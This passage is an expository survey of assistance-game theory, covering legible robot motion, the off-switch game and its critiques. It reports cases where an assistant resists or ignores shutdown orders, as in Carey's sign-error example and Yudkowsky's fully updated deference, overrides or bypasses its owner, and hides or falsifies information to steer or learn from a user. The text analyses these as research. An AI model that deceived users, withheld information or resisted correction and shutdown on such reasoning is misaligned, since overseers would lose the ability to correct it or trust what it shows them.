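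The formula assumes that an assistant makes good use of the answers it receives, but language models often don't. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that getting the final answer right remains the main difficulty even after a model has asked a question and received a reply. *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that on programming tasks, extra questions can bring in irrelevant material that cancels out the benefit of the useful answers. An ideal decision maker would ignore the irrelevant material and lose only the time and effort spent asking.

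### Motion that shows a belief

A robot can also tell a person something through how it moves. In 2013, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished *predictable* motion, which is what an observer would expect if she already knew the robot's goal, from *legible* motion, which lets her work out the goal early. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives their measure of legibility as

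∫ P(g* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

where g* is the true goal and f(t) gives more weight to the early part of the movement. It is the observer's average confidence in the right goal.

The observer in this theory expects the robot to move efficiently. In *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020), she gives each goal a weight of exp(−d), where d is the extra distance the robot will have travelled if it now goes straight to that goal, compared with the shortest path from the start. Suppose two cups are 24 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 7 cm to the left and the other 7 cm to the right, so that the shortest path to either is 25 cm. If the hand heads straight for the right-hand cup, then after 5 cm it has made no detour for that cup and one of 0.96 cm for the other. If both cups were equally likely at first, the observer now gives the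 right-hand cup a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.96), or 0.72. If the hand instead swings out to a point 4 cm forward and 4 cm to the right, the probability is 0.93, and the whole movement to the cup is 25.9 cm long instead of 25.

In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, people who were showing a goal took similar detours, but the robot in an assistance game has no goal of its own to reveal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) argues that a robot which a person partly steers should use its movements to reveal what it believes *she* wants, and how sure it is. The robot moves legibly towards the goal it has inferred and adjusts how much control it takes to match its confidence. If it is wrong about the cup, she sees the mistake early, while she can still correct it. The robot can therefore use the detour to ask whether its guess is right, and she needs to respond only if it is wrong.

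*Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) describes an experiment in which people and a robot worked together more fluently when the robot moved legibly than when it moved predictably. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier studies confirm that legible motion conveys intent and can lead people to give more informative feedback, but its effect on the quality of their corrections remains largely unexplored. In most of this work, engineers reward legibility directly. In an assistance game, the robot would take a longer, more legible path only if it expected the person to do something useful with what they learned from it.

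### When a helpful assistant hides things

An assistant that wants what the person wants can sometimes have reason to keep information from her, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In their version of the game, each player may see only part of the world. The assistant's action *interferes* with her observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given her more information.

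Sometimes an assistant does best by revealing bad news. In one example, it tries to install software on a remote machine, and the attempt succeeds half the time. A person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. If she can't tell, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant first switches on the error log, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average rises to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person sees to reach the best outcome.

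This changes when the assistant has information the person lacks. For example, a person asks a computer for a list of available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions will work with the rest of her system, but she doesn't, and it can influence her only by removing entries from the list. If the list has four versions and one is compatible, she picks correctly a quarter of the time by guessing from the full list. If the assistant hides the other three, she always picks correctly, even if she doesn't realise that it edited the list.

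This seems to contradict a standard theorem, that free information never hurts a single decision maker. If she sees a signal o before choosing, then

E_o[max_a E(R | a, o)] ≥ max_a E(R | a),

because she can always ignore the signal and choose as she would have without it. These are the first two terms of the question formula. The inequality holds for a fixed source of information, but the assistant decides what to hide according to what it knows. A person who learns only that three versions are missing has lost information, because for all she knows, the assistant removed them at random. Hiding three at random would leave her chance of success at a quarter. If she knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, the shorter list tells her something that the full one didn't.

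Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy, which includes how the assistant's actions depend on what it knows. They prove that there is always an optimal policy pair in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere, even in games where some of its actions must interfere. This extends the theorem about single decision makers to two players with the same payoff. An assistant that could tell her which version to choose wouldn't need to hide anything either, if talking didn't lower their payoff and she understood the message.

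The assistant may also interfere to learn her preferences, which is harder to defend. In one example, she is choosing between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. She cares slightly about the brand of processor, but much more about whether a computer is built around ordinary processors or graphics chips, and the assistant will have to make that second choice for her later. If it makes one of the computers look as though it has graphics chips, her choice shows which kind she prefers.

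Suppose the right brand is worth 1 and the right type of computer 10, and that the assistant starts with no idea of her preferences. If it shows her the truth, she gets 1 now and an average of 5 later, for a total of 6. If it shows her the false picture, she gets the right brand half the time but always gets the right type of computer later, for an average total of 10.5. Asking her would give her 11 minus a penalty for the question, so deceiving her is better than asking only if that penalty is more than 0.5.

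Emmons and colleagues note that questions become burdensome when there are many decisions. They also prove that the assistant has no need to interfere with what the person sees if the two can communicate freely in both directions. The calculation leaves out any loss of trust if the person finds out about the interference. She might doubt the next thing the assistant showed her, even if it was true and urgent.

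They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world even when the assistant hides things. Real users seldom know the policy, so the distinction protects them less than it does in the theorem.

The remaining reason for an assistant to withhold information is that people make mistakes. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses between two options for a computer command. The better option is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The full manual shows which option is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. If she always chose the better option, she would average 4 with either. But she is assumed to be noisily rational, which means she chooses the worse option more often when she expects the difference to be small. With the rationality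 parameter β set to 1, she averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she makes more mistakes when she knows the difference is only 1.

The calculation doesn't include the document's length, although their intuition is that a long document is easier to misread. In this model she makes mistakes because the stakes look small, and changing β can reverse the result. With β = 0.1, she averages 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, because the manual makes her more careful when the difference is 7. An assistant that hides details to help her choose therefore needs a good model of her mistakes. The theorem about free information doesn't apply, because it assumes that she makes the best choice given what she sees.

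Emmons and colleagues also simulated the balance between helping a person and depriving her of information. The person chose one of five products, each with two qualities that were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. She saw one quality of each product, while the assistant saw the other quality of some of them and could hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding products, up to a point.

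Whether hiding products helps depends on how well the person chooses. If the assistant knows its part of the quality for two of the five products and shows only the one it rates highest, the average payoff is about 1.21. That is more than the 1.00 she would get by choosing at random from all five, but less than the 1.33 she would get, with nothing hidden, by reliably choosing the best of what she could see. An assistant that underestimates her judgement would take over a decision that she makes better herself.

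These examples are relevant to current products because an assistant that searches the web and returns a summary is always deciding what the user won't see. Emmons and colleagues suggest that such systems could tell users when they withhold something and let them override that decision. An auditor could also give the assistant an easy and reliable way to explain itself and ask questions. The assistant would then not need to hide things to convey what it knows or to learn what the user wants. If it still hid things, the auditor would have to ask whether it was trying to protect the user from her own mistakes or pursuing something she didn't want.

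## Why an uncertain assistant lets itself be switched off

An assistant that waits for permission gets one of two answers, "go ahead" or "stop". In the off-switch game, "stop" means that the person switches the assistant off. Waiting gains nothing if she decides at random, but it can help if her decision depends on what the action is worth to her.

Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to delete a large folder of old files. Deleting it is worth U to the owner. With probability 0.6 she has finished with the files and U is 10, and with probability 0.4 she still needs them and U is −10. She knows which is true but hasn't managed to tell the assistant. As before, the assistant can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait for her decision.

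Deleting the folder immediately yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she always decides correctly, waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the assistant exactly when the deletion would hurt her. Waiting therefore yields 4 more than the best alternative.

### The incentive to wait

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the assistant's incentive to wait as

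Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

The first term is the average payoff from waiting. The second is the best the assistant can do without her, by acting or by switching itself off. So Δ is the smaller of two advantages:

- over acting at once, E[π(U)U] − E[U] = E[−U(1 − π(U))];
- over switching off, E[π(U)U] − 0 = E[π(U)U].

A rational person allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. The quantity −U(1 − π(U)) is then zero for every good action and positive for every bad one, so its average, which measures the harm she prevents, can't be negative. Likewise, π(U)U is positive for every good action that she allows and zero for every bad one, so its average, which measures the benefit she lets through, can't be negative either. Since neither advantage can be negative, Δ can't be. If the assistant thinks that U could be positive or negative, both advantages are positive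 and so is Δ. For the folder, the advantages are 4 and 6, so Δ is 4.

This is the main theorem of the off-switch game. It is a version of the theorem that free information never hurts a decision maker. Here the assistant is the decision maker, and the information is the person's decision about whether to switch it off.

The result holds however confident the assistant is, as long as it isn't certain. If it thinks there is a 0.99 probability that she has finished with the files, deleting the folder yields 9.8 on average and waiting yields 9.9. The assistant also has no reason to switch itself off before she decides. If the probability is only 0.3, deleting the folder yields −4 on average and switching off yields 0, but waiting yields 3, because she may still want the files deleted.

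The proof assumes that the person knows U and acts on it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues object in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024) that people often know less than the AI does. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the assistant's uncertainty must also be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, and it must treat the person's interventions as reasonably rational signals of what she wants.

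### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the deletion would be good or bad for her. Waiting then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2, the payoff from acting at once, as long as e is below 0.4. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting yields 5, so the assistant still defers. At 45 per cent, waiting yields 1.5, so the assistant deletes the folder without asking.

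The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the assistant would be wrong if it acted on its own. If the possible gain and loss are equal, the assistant defers exactly when she is less likely to be wrong than it is. An assistant that is 99 per cent sure therefore defers only to someone who is wrong less than one time in a hundred.

We get the same threshold, e = 0.4, by considering what the assistant should conclude once she presses the switch. If e is 0.1, the probability that she still needs the files rises from 0.4 to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. Deleting them would then be worth −7.1 on average, so the assistant has no reason to undo her decision. If e were above 0.4, deleting the files would still have a positive average value after she pressed the switch, and the assistant would do better to ignore her.

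When a wrong action would do much more harm than a right one would do good, as with the milk allergy, the assistant has to weigh the payoffs as well as the error rates. In that example, acting yields 10 with probability 0.95 and −90 with probability 0.05, for an expected payoff of 5. Waiting has an expected payoff of 9.5 − 14e, where e is the person's error rate. The assistant should therefore wait if e is below about 0.32, even though its own guess would be wrong only one time in twenty.

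At the other extreme is the machine that knows U, which has no use for a fallible person's decision. Any chance of error on her part makes it act if U is 10 and switch itself off if U is −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as a corollary of their theorem. (Their printed formula has the positive and negative cases the wrong way round.)

Sometimes an assistant is right not to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong with its driving. Suppose the car is 99 per cent sure that it should carry on, the toddler presses the switch at random half the time, and the stakes are again 10 and −10. Waiting for the toddler's decision then yields 4.9 on average, while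 driving on yields 9.8. The argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult passenger with a physical disability.

Adults don't make mistakes at a fixed rate either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational person, who errs more often when less is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)),

where a larger β makes her more reliable. (They write β for the reciprocal of this quantity.) With β at 0.1, she makes the wrong choice about the folder 27 per cent of the time, so waiting yields 3.3 and the assistant defers. If deleting a smaller folder is worth only 1 or −1, with the same probabilities, she errs 47.5 per cent of the time. Waiting then yields 0.125 and acting yields 0.2, so the assistant doesn't ask. An assistant that bothers people about important things and handles trivial ones itself sounds ideal, but this result depends on people being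 more careful when more is at stake. Someone who panics in an emergency would produce the opposite pattern.

### Beliefs with many possible values

The theorem also holds when U has more than two possible values. In *Human Compatible*, Russell considers an assistant that might book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant waits and Alice decides correctly, she approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Δ is therefore 18 − 10 = 8.

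Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly work with a Gaussian (bell-curve) belief about U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the mean is zero and the person is rational, waiting is worth half the average absolute value of U, or about 0.4σ, so the incentive to wait grows in proportion to the assistant's uncertainty. The incentive shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. With a mean of 2, as in the folder example, Δ is about 3.1 when σ is 10 and 1.2 when σ is 5, but less than 0.01 when σ is 1. When σ is 1, the assistant still prefers to wait, but a very slight inconvenience would be enough to stop it from waiting.

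For a fallible person, they derive a formula that separates her usefulness from the harm she may do:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, which measures how much more likely she is to allow an action when it becomes slightly better. C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The formula follows from a property of bell curves: E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)] for any smooth function f. Setting f = π gives the value of waiting, and subtracting the value of the assistant's best guess gives Δ.

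The term |μ| · Pr(C) is what the assistant would lose if it were overruled equally often but at random, regardless of what the action is worth. The other term is what the assistant gains because the person's decisions depend on that worth. If on average she is no more likely to allow good actions than bad ones, this gain is zero or negative and the assistant has no reason to wait. If the mean μ is exactly zero, the first term vanishes, and the assistant benefits from waiting for anyone whose decisions are even slightly informative.

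Suppose the mean is 2 and σ is 10, and she misjudges U by a random amount that also follows a bell curve. If her errors have a standard deviation of 10, Δ falls from 3.1 to 1.9. Δ reaches zero only when that standard deviation is about 40, so waiting for her is worthwhile even if her errors have a standard deviation nearly four times σ. This is because the assistant's initial guess that U is positive is wrong 42 per cent of the time.

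### Too much doubt

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers against exaggerating an assistant's uncertainty to make it defer, because it will then hand over decisions that it would make better itself. Suppose that 95 per cent of owners have finished with such folders and that owners err one time in ten. Acting at once yields 9 on average and waiting yields 8.5. If designers set the probability that an owner has finished at only 0.6, the assistant would wait and lose an average of 0.5 each time.

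In this example, misplaced confidence is worse than misplaced doubt. If the true probability is 0.6 and the assistant believes it is 0.95, it deletes the folder and averages 2, when waiting would have averaged 5. But designers can't avoid the tradeoff by always erring towards doubt. In a simulation with a population of customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an assistant was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Uncertainty beyond that level strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that a machine that lets people turn it off is likely to be less valuable than one that doesn't.

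### The off-switch game as a Bayesian game

Game theory normally assumes that every player picks her best option, but the fallible person in the original game follows a fixed rule that sometimes picks the worse one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) fixes this by modelling the assistant's uncertainty as moves by chance at the start of the game, a standard device in Bayesian games. Chance first draws U and then draws either a person who maximises her utility or one who minimises it, and the assistant sees neither draw.

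The person who minimises her own utility is a device for modelling human error. With two options, every mistake means picking the worse one, so to the assistant, a person who errs one time in ten is equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of facing a minimiser and a nine-in-ten chance of facing a maximiser. The maximiser and the minimiser each choose perfectly by their own standards, so the usual methods of game theory apply.

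Wängberg and colleagues also let her make different kinds of mistake at different rates. Let p be the probability that the action is good, G its average benefit when it is good and L its average harm when it is bad. She wrongly stops a good action with probability e₁ and wrongly allows a bad one with probability e₂. Waiting then yields

p(1 − e₁)G − (1 − p)e₂L.

The assistant should act at once if p·e₁·G, the benefit the owner would wrongly block, is greater than (1 − p)(1 − e₂)L, the harm she would prevent. (The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in its last term, but the proof has the right one.) With e₁ and e₂ both equal to e, waiting in the folder example again yields 6 − 10e. If the owner approves everything, waiting adds nothing, because it yields 2, the same as acting. If she approves every good deletion and catches just one bad one in ten, waiting yields 2.4. Waiting is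 therefore worthwhile even if the owner nearly always clicks "yes", provided her rare refusals are reliable.

Wängberg and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that these five numbers determine what the assistant should do for any belief and any pattern of mistakes. Their formula multiplies her average accuracy by the average stakes, which works only if her accuracy doesn't depend on how large the stakes are. A noisily rational person is more accurate when the stakes are higher. Suppose the stakes for the folder are 1 nine times in ten and 91 one time in ten, so that they still average 10. She guesses when they are 1 and never errs when they are 91. Her overall error rate is 45 per cent, so waiting is worth 1.5 according to the formula, and acting looks better. Waiting is actually worth 5.55, because she gets all the important decisions right.

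The original definition of Δ already allowed for any belief and any function π(U), so it handles this case correctly. Only the formula with the slope needed a bell curve. The Bayesian version therefore corrects the description of the person more than it extends the results. Wängberg and colleagues class the game as non-cooperative, because an assistant that thinks someone is too irrational to know what is good for her will refuse to let her decide, even though its only aim is to serve her.

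### The off-switch game as a signalling game

Both versions start with the assistant's belief about U and leave out how the assistant learns it from her behaviour. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this step. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message, and another player reads it and acts.

Benavoli and colleagues use the example of a cook making risotto, whose taste in butter the assistant doesn't know. She sends it a list of comparisons, such as preferring 6.5 units of butter to 3.5. The assistant uses these to estimate how much she would like any amount, and how unsure it should be about each estimate. When it considers a new recipe, it can make it at once, keep to the best one she already knows, or let her decide. If she decides, she compares the two recipes with some random error in her judgement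 of each. Benavoli and colleagues consider this a more realistic account of human error than one in which a person sometimes minimises her own utility.

They prove what the assistant should do in four cases. The folder example shows the pattern, using an error rate of 0.1 for the fallible owner.

| | The assistant is sure that U is 10 | The assistant is unsure of U |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | waiting 10, acting 10 | waiting 6, acting 2 |
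| She errs one time in ten | waiting 9, acting 10 | waiting 5, acting 2 |

In the left-hand column, waiting at best ties with the assistant's best alternative. So an assistant will defer to a fallible person only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Uncertainty is not enough, since an unsure assistant would still act without her if she erred 45 per cent of the time.

Benavoli and colleagues interpret any failure to defer as disabling the off switch. This fits an assistant that acts without deferring, but not one that does nothing because it expects the new recipe to be worse. In a longer paper from the same year, they describe failure to defer as avoiding human supervision, which is closer to what they prove. That paper also proposes ranking shutdown instructions above all other goals.

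Their result holds whether or not the assistant is right. An assistant that replaces its whole belief about the folder with a single best estimate, U = 2, values waiting for the fallible owner at 1.8 and acting at 2. It therefore deletes the folder, although waiting would have yielded 5. Benavoli and colleagues warn against estimating preferences with models that give a single prediction and no measure of uncertainty for this reason. Their earlier paper gives neural networks as an example. Their longer paper limits the warning to networks that give only single predictions, which is fairer, because engineers can build networks that also give a measure of uncertainty.

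Benavoli and colleagues illustrated the point with 1,000 simulated people, each of whom gave the assistant 30 error-prone comparisons. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three others, which used different approximations of the full belief, deferred in some cases and differed little from one another. The theorem already implied the first result. The similarity among the other three is more informative because it suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty may be enough. However, all four assistants were given the true distribution of tastes from which the simulated people were drawn, which Benavoli and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice.

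The signalling version can also easily include the effort of answering. If being consulted lowers the owner's payoff by c, an assistant that is unsure about the folder and trusts her judgement completely will wait only if c is below 4. An assistant that is sure of U will never wait, even for a person who never errs, because any positive c breaks the tie in the table. Benavoli and colleagues conclude from this that people who want to keep control shouldn't penalise a machine for consulting them.

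An assistant that consults the cook may still propose a poor recipe. The longer paper compares several rules for choosing which recipe to suggest. One picks the recipe with the largest expected improvement, while another, called "corporate", picks the one the cook is most likely to accept. If she never errs and the assistant knows her taste, she will accept anything better than her usual risotto, so the corporate rule ranks a tiny improvement and the best possible recipe equally. The rule is called "corporate" because a company that charges per use gains from suggesting a long series of small improvements.

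They also conclude that the cook couldn't gain by lying about her taste, because the assistant uses whatever she says to maximise her payoff. This rules out a conflict of interest, but the literal truth still isn't always the best message. In the paperclip game, someone who slightly preferred staples did better by acting as if she had no preference, because the assistant would have overreacted to the truth.

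Benavoli and colleagues allow one exception of their own. A cook might foresee that her erratic judgement will favour the old recipe when the new one would suit her better. They argue that she should then mislead the assistant into ranking the old one higher too, at least if she and the assistant will interact only once. But this serves her mistaken judgement, not her taste. She would do better to exaggerate in favour of the new risotto, so that the assistant became confident enough to make it without asking her.

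## When deference breaks down

According to the off-switch theorem, an uncertain assistant gains by deferring to its owner if she knows what an action is worth to her and decides accordingly. The proof makes assumptions about her judgement, the assistant's beliefs and how the assistant makes decisions. Critics have questioned all of these assumptions, and some have found games in which a well-meaning assistant overrides its owner.

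### Obeying a fallible person

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the assistant learns from the person's orders. In each round she orders an action, and the assistant either obeys or does something else. The options change from round to round but θ doesn't, so each order is also evidence about what she will want later.

Suppose a woman orders a coffee every morning. Her taste never changes, but one morning in ten she names the wrong coffee. If the right coffee scores 10 and the wrong one 0, an assistant that always obeys averages 9. Another assistant starts with no idea of her taste and pours whichever coffee she has ordered most often. By the third morning it pours the right one 97 per cent of the time and averages 9.7, and its average approaches 10 as the orders accumulate. If she errs three mornings in ten, obeying averages only 7, so the second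 assistant can gain more by overruling her, but each order is weaker evidence of her taste. On the third morning it averages 7.8, achieving 28 per cent of the possible improvement over obeying, compared with 72 per cent when she errs one morning in ten.

Milli and colleagues prove a general version. An assistant that has an accurate model of the person, and acts on the average θ under its current belief, never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if she never makes a mistake. As the assistant learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. A person who insists on obedience therefore rules out an assistant that chooses better than she does.

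The advantage can turn into a loss if the assistant's model of her is wrong. Suppose she never misspeaks, but asks for milk one morning in ten because her stomach is upset, and the model doesn't account for upset stomachs. Once the assistant has learned that she usually wants black, it treats every order for milk as a slip and pours black. It earns 9 on average, while blind obedience would earn 10.

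In simulations, Milli and colleagues varied how many features of the outcome an assistant included in its model of a person's preferences. When the model left out features the person cared about, the assistant obeyed her less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient assistant. When the model included irrelevant features, the assistant obeyed her more than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

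Misjudging how often a person makes mistakes doesn't always change what an assistant does. If she is noisily rational, an assistant that ignores its prior and acts on whichever θ best explains her orders will choose the same actions whatever level of rationality it assumes. The ideal assistant weighs her orders against its prior, so it gives them too little weight if it underrates her rationality. The assistant that ignores its prior also follows her first order whenever any assistant that acts on an estimate of θ would.

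Milli and colleagues use this initial obedience to test the assistant's model. The assistant obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how many of them it would have followed if each had been the first. If it wouldn't have followed nearly all of them, its model probably lacks a feature, and it goes on obeying. In the simulation, assistants that lacked features did better with this test than without it, and the others did just as well. But the test wouldn't detect the upset stomach, because an order for milk, on its own, looks like an order from somebody who takes milk.

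### A mistake in the assistant's code

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a more basic error in the assistant, which no order can correct. In the paper's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has flipped a sign, so that the assistant calculates the gamble's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

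The faulty assistant gambles no matter what she orders, because it prefers the gamble for both values of θ. In 5 per cent of games the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average is −1.05.

If she orders the assistant to shut down after it has chosen the gamble but before the harm occurs, the faulty assistant carries on. It assumes that she gives the best order at least 99 per cent of the time, but shutting down is worth 0, and no θ that it recognises makes the gamble worth less than that. It therefore has to treat her order as one of her rare mistakes. In off-switch game terms, it is certain that U is positive, so it has nothing to gain by waiting. The designers made it uncertain about θ, as Russell recommends, but left it certain that stopping would be wrong.

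A wider prior would have helped. Suppose the assistant had allowed a 10 per cent chance that its reward function had the wrong sign, and expected a mistaken shutdown order one time in two hundred. Her order would have raised the probability of losing 50 from 0.05 to about 0.91, and the assistant would have stopped.

Carey answers that designers can't foresee every error. No computer can reason about all possible worlds and all possible values, so real systems will rely on approximations, which can contain mistakes too. The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose doesn't solve the problem either. Carey imagines an assistant that records a better action and a worse one as the same action. During the trial, it sees the person order that action every time, so it predicts the orders perfectly and passes. From then on, it performs the worse action. If the better action is shutting down,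 the assistant will ignore every order to shut down.

Carey also considered an assistant hard-coded to obey shutdown orders. The person could then order the safe action and shut the assistant down if it gambled, which gave an average of 0.9. This protection failed when the assistant could reach the gamble by a route that gave the person no chance to shut it down. Adding a large reward for shutting down made even the correctly programmed assistant switch itself off. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function.

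The payoffs in these games are extreme. If the chance of a sign error were below about 6 per cent, the user would gain from using the assistant even without an off switch. But an off switch is most useful when something else has already failed, so testing it on a faulty machine is reasonable.

### Fully updated deference

The AI's uncertainty about what people want can also run out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

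He argues that an assistant defers because the person's decisions reflect what she wants, but that it can also learn what she wants from much else that she does. As it learns, its incentive to wait, Δ, shrinks. Once the assistant has learned everything it expects to learn from her, Δ is zero. If she is at all fallible, or if consulting her takes any effort, it then does better not to ask. Russell concedes that any remaining doubt about θ makes no difference if the assistant can't resolve it.

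None of this harms the person if the assistant has learned what she wants. Yudkowsky's next premise is that it probably won't have, because nobody knows how to write down a prior that would lead from all the available evidence to what people actually value. An assistant with any prior we can write may therefore end up sure of something else. Astral Codex Ten's blog post about the dispute, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), gives a joking example in which an AI programmed to optimise human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only of the colour, so people could correct it about that but not about the paperclips.

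An assistant may resist shutdown even before it has learned anything, because it expects to learn later. Suppose the person wants either paperclips or staples, with equal probability, and has no use for the other. The assistant can make 100 items, and she could make 60 on her own. If it has to decide now, it expects any mixture to include 50 items she wants, so it does better to let her switch it off and make 60 herself. But if it can avoid being switched off, watch which items she picks up, and then make 95 of the right kind, it prefers to stay on. The prospect of learning from her, which was its reason to defer, has become a reason to resist. If she wants string, which the assistant's prior ruled out, its 95 items are worthless to her, and by staying on it has prevented her from making 60 pieces of string.

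Defenders of assistance games reply that an assistant doesn't need to defer once it has learned what the person it helps wants. If its prior gave her real preferences some probability and it has drawn the right conclusions from good evidence, she is better off letting it proceed than switching it off. On this view, the harm comes from the mistaken prior, the problem Carey raised, and not from the end of deference. Russell hopes, according to a researcher who discussed the question with him, that cognitive science can keep up with AI, so that the best available model of human preferences is always good enough for the AI systems of the time.

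Critics answer that this concedes their main point. They wanted deference as insurance in case researchers failed to work out how machines should learn human values, and it can't serve that purpose if it is reliable only when researchers succeed. A more cautious procedure would have the assistant learn first, with no power to act, so that people could inspect what it had learned. This would give up the benefits of planning learning and action together, and it would work only if the inspection were reliable.

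Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that uncertainty makes a machine permanently correctable. It is weaker against the claim that uncertainty helps for a while, because an assistant that can't easily avoid the off switch or learn what the person wants by watching still gains by letting the person decide.

### Evidence from elsewhere

In the off-switch game, the person is the assistant's only source of information. In practice it may have others. Take the assistant that is considering whether to delete a folder, which is worth 10 if the owner has finished with the files (probability 0.6) and −10 if she hasn't. It can now also read a log of when she last opened the folder, and the log points to the right answer 95 per cent of the time. She errs one time in ten. Following the log yields

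0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5,

while waiting for her yields 5, so the assistant reads the log.

Without the log, the assistant would have consulted her, but after reading it, the assistant has no use for her decision. If the log contains evidence that she has finished with the files, the probability that she has rises to 0.97, and deleting the folder at once is worth 9.3, compared with 8.7 for waiting. If the log contains evidence that she still needs them, the probability falls to 0.07, and the assistant does better to leave the folder alone than to risk her approving the deletion by mistake.

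If the owner never makes mistakes and consulting her is free, the assistant lets her decide. But if consulting her lowers the payoff by 1, the assistant again follows the log and never asks her.

This needn't be bad for her. The log records her own behaviour, which Russell's principles count as evidence, and it is more accurate than she is. But the assistant may have misunderstood the log. If she reads the files through a program that leaves no trace there, the assistant will be confident and wrong, and it won't have asked her, which is the one step that could have revealed the mistake. A designer who worries about such errors has a reason to make the assistant consult her even when it is confident.

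### When each side knows something

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), both the person and the assistant can have private information. The game otherwise favours deference, because the two share a payoff, the person is perfectly rational, and consulting her carries no penalty.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

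| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and 2 with version 2.0, so she refuses if she has 1.0 and agrees if she has 2.0, for an average payoff of 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and consulting her only about modern code. Legacy code then yields 3 or −1, and modern code yields 5 if she agrees and 0 if she refuses, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. This is the optimal policy pair, so an assistant that shares her goals exactly bypasses her half the time. Her answers suit modern code, but she would refuse legacy code on the computer where it works and allow it on the one where it fails.

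If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always leave the decision to her, and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, the assistant can always defer if it has enough different messages to report whatever it observes. It can also always defer if she already knows everything relevant that it knows. If the assistant knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to defer.

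Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. One variant of the game has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, all equally likely.

| Her system | Running type A | Running type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking. She agrees only if the digit is 2, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running type A without asking and asking only about type B, which she refuses only if she has version 1.0. The average payoff is then 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the assistant always asked. A better-informed person can make finer decisions about type B, but only if the assistant doesn't also ask her about type A.

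Reducing what the assistant knows can also make it defer less. In another example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant that fixes bugs consults its user less often once it can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many".

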